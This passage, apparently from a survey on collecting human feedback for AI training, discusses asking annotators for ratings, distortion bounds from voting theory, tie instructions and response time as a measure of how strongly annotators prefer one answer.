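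Developers can also ask directly how good an answer is. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier work on voting shows that a number of ratings that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of options is enough to keep the distortion below a fixed limit. The ratings have to reflect real differences in value, which is hard to ensure when people use the same scale differently. Telling annotators to declare a tie unless one answer is clearly better takes less effort, but Zhao and colleagues expect this to work only where a coarse notion of success is enough. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time an annotator takes to choose can also indicate how strong the preference is, and developers can record it without asking anything more.
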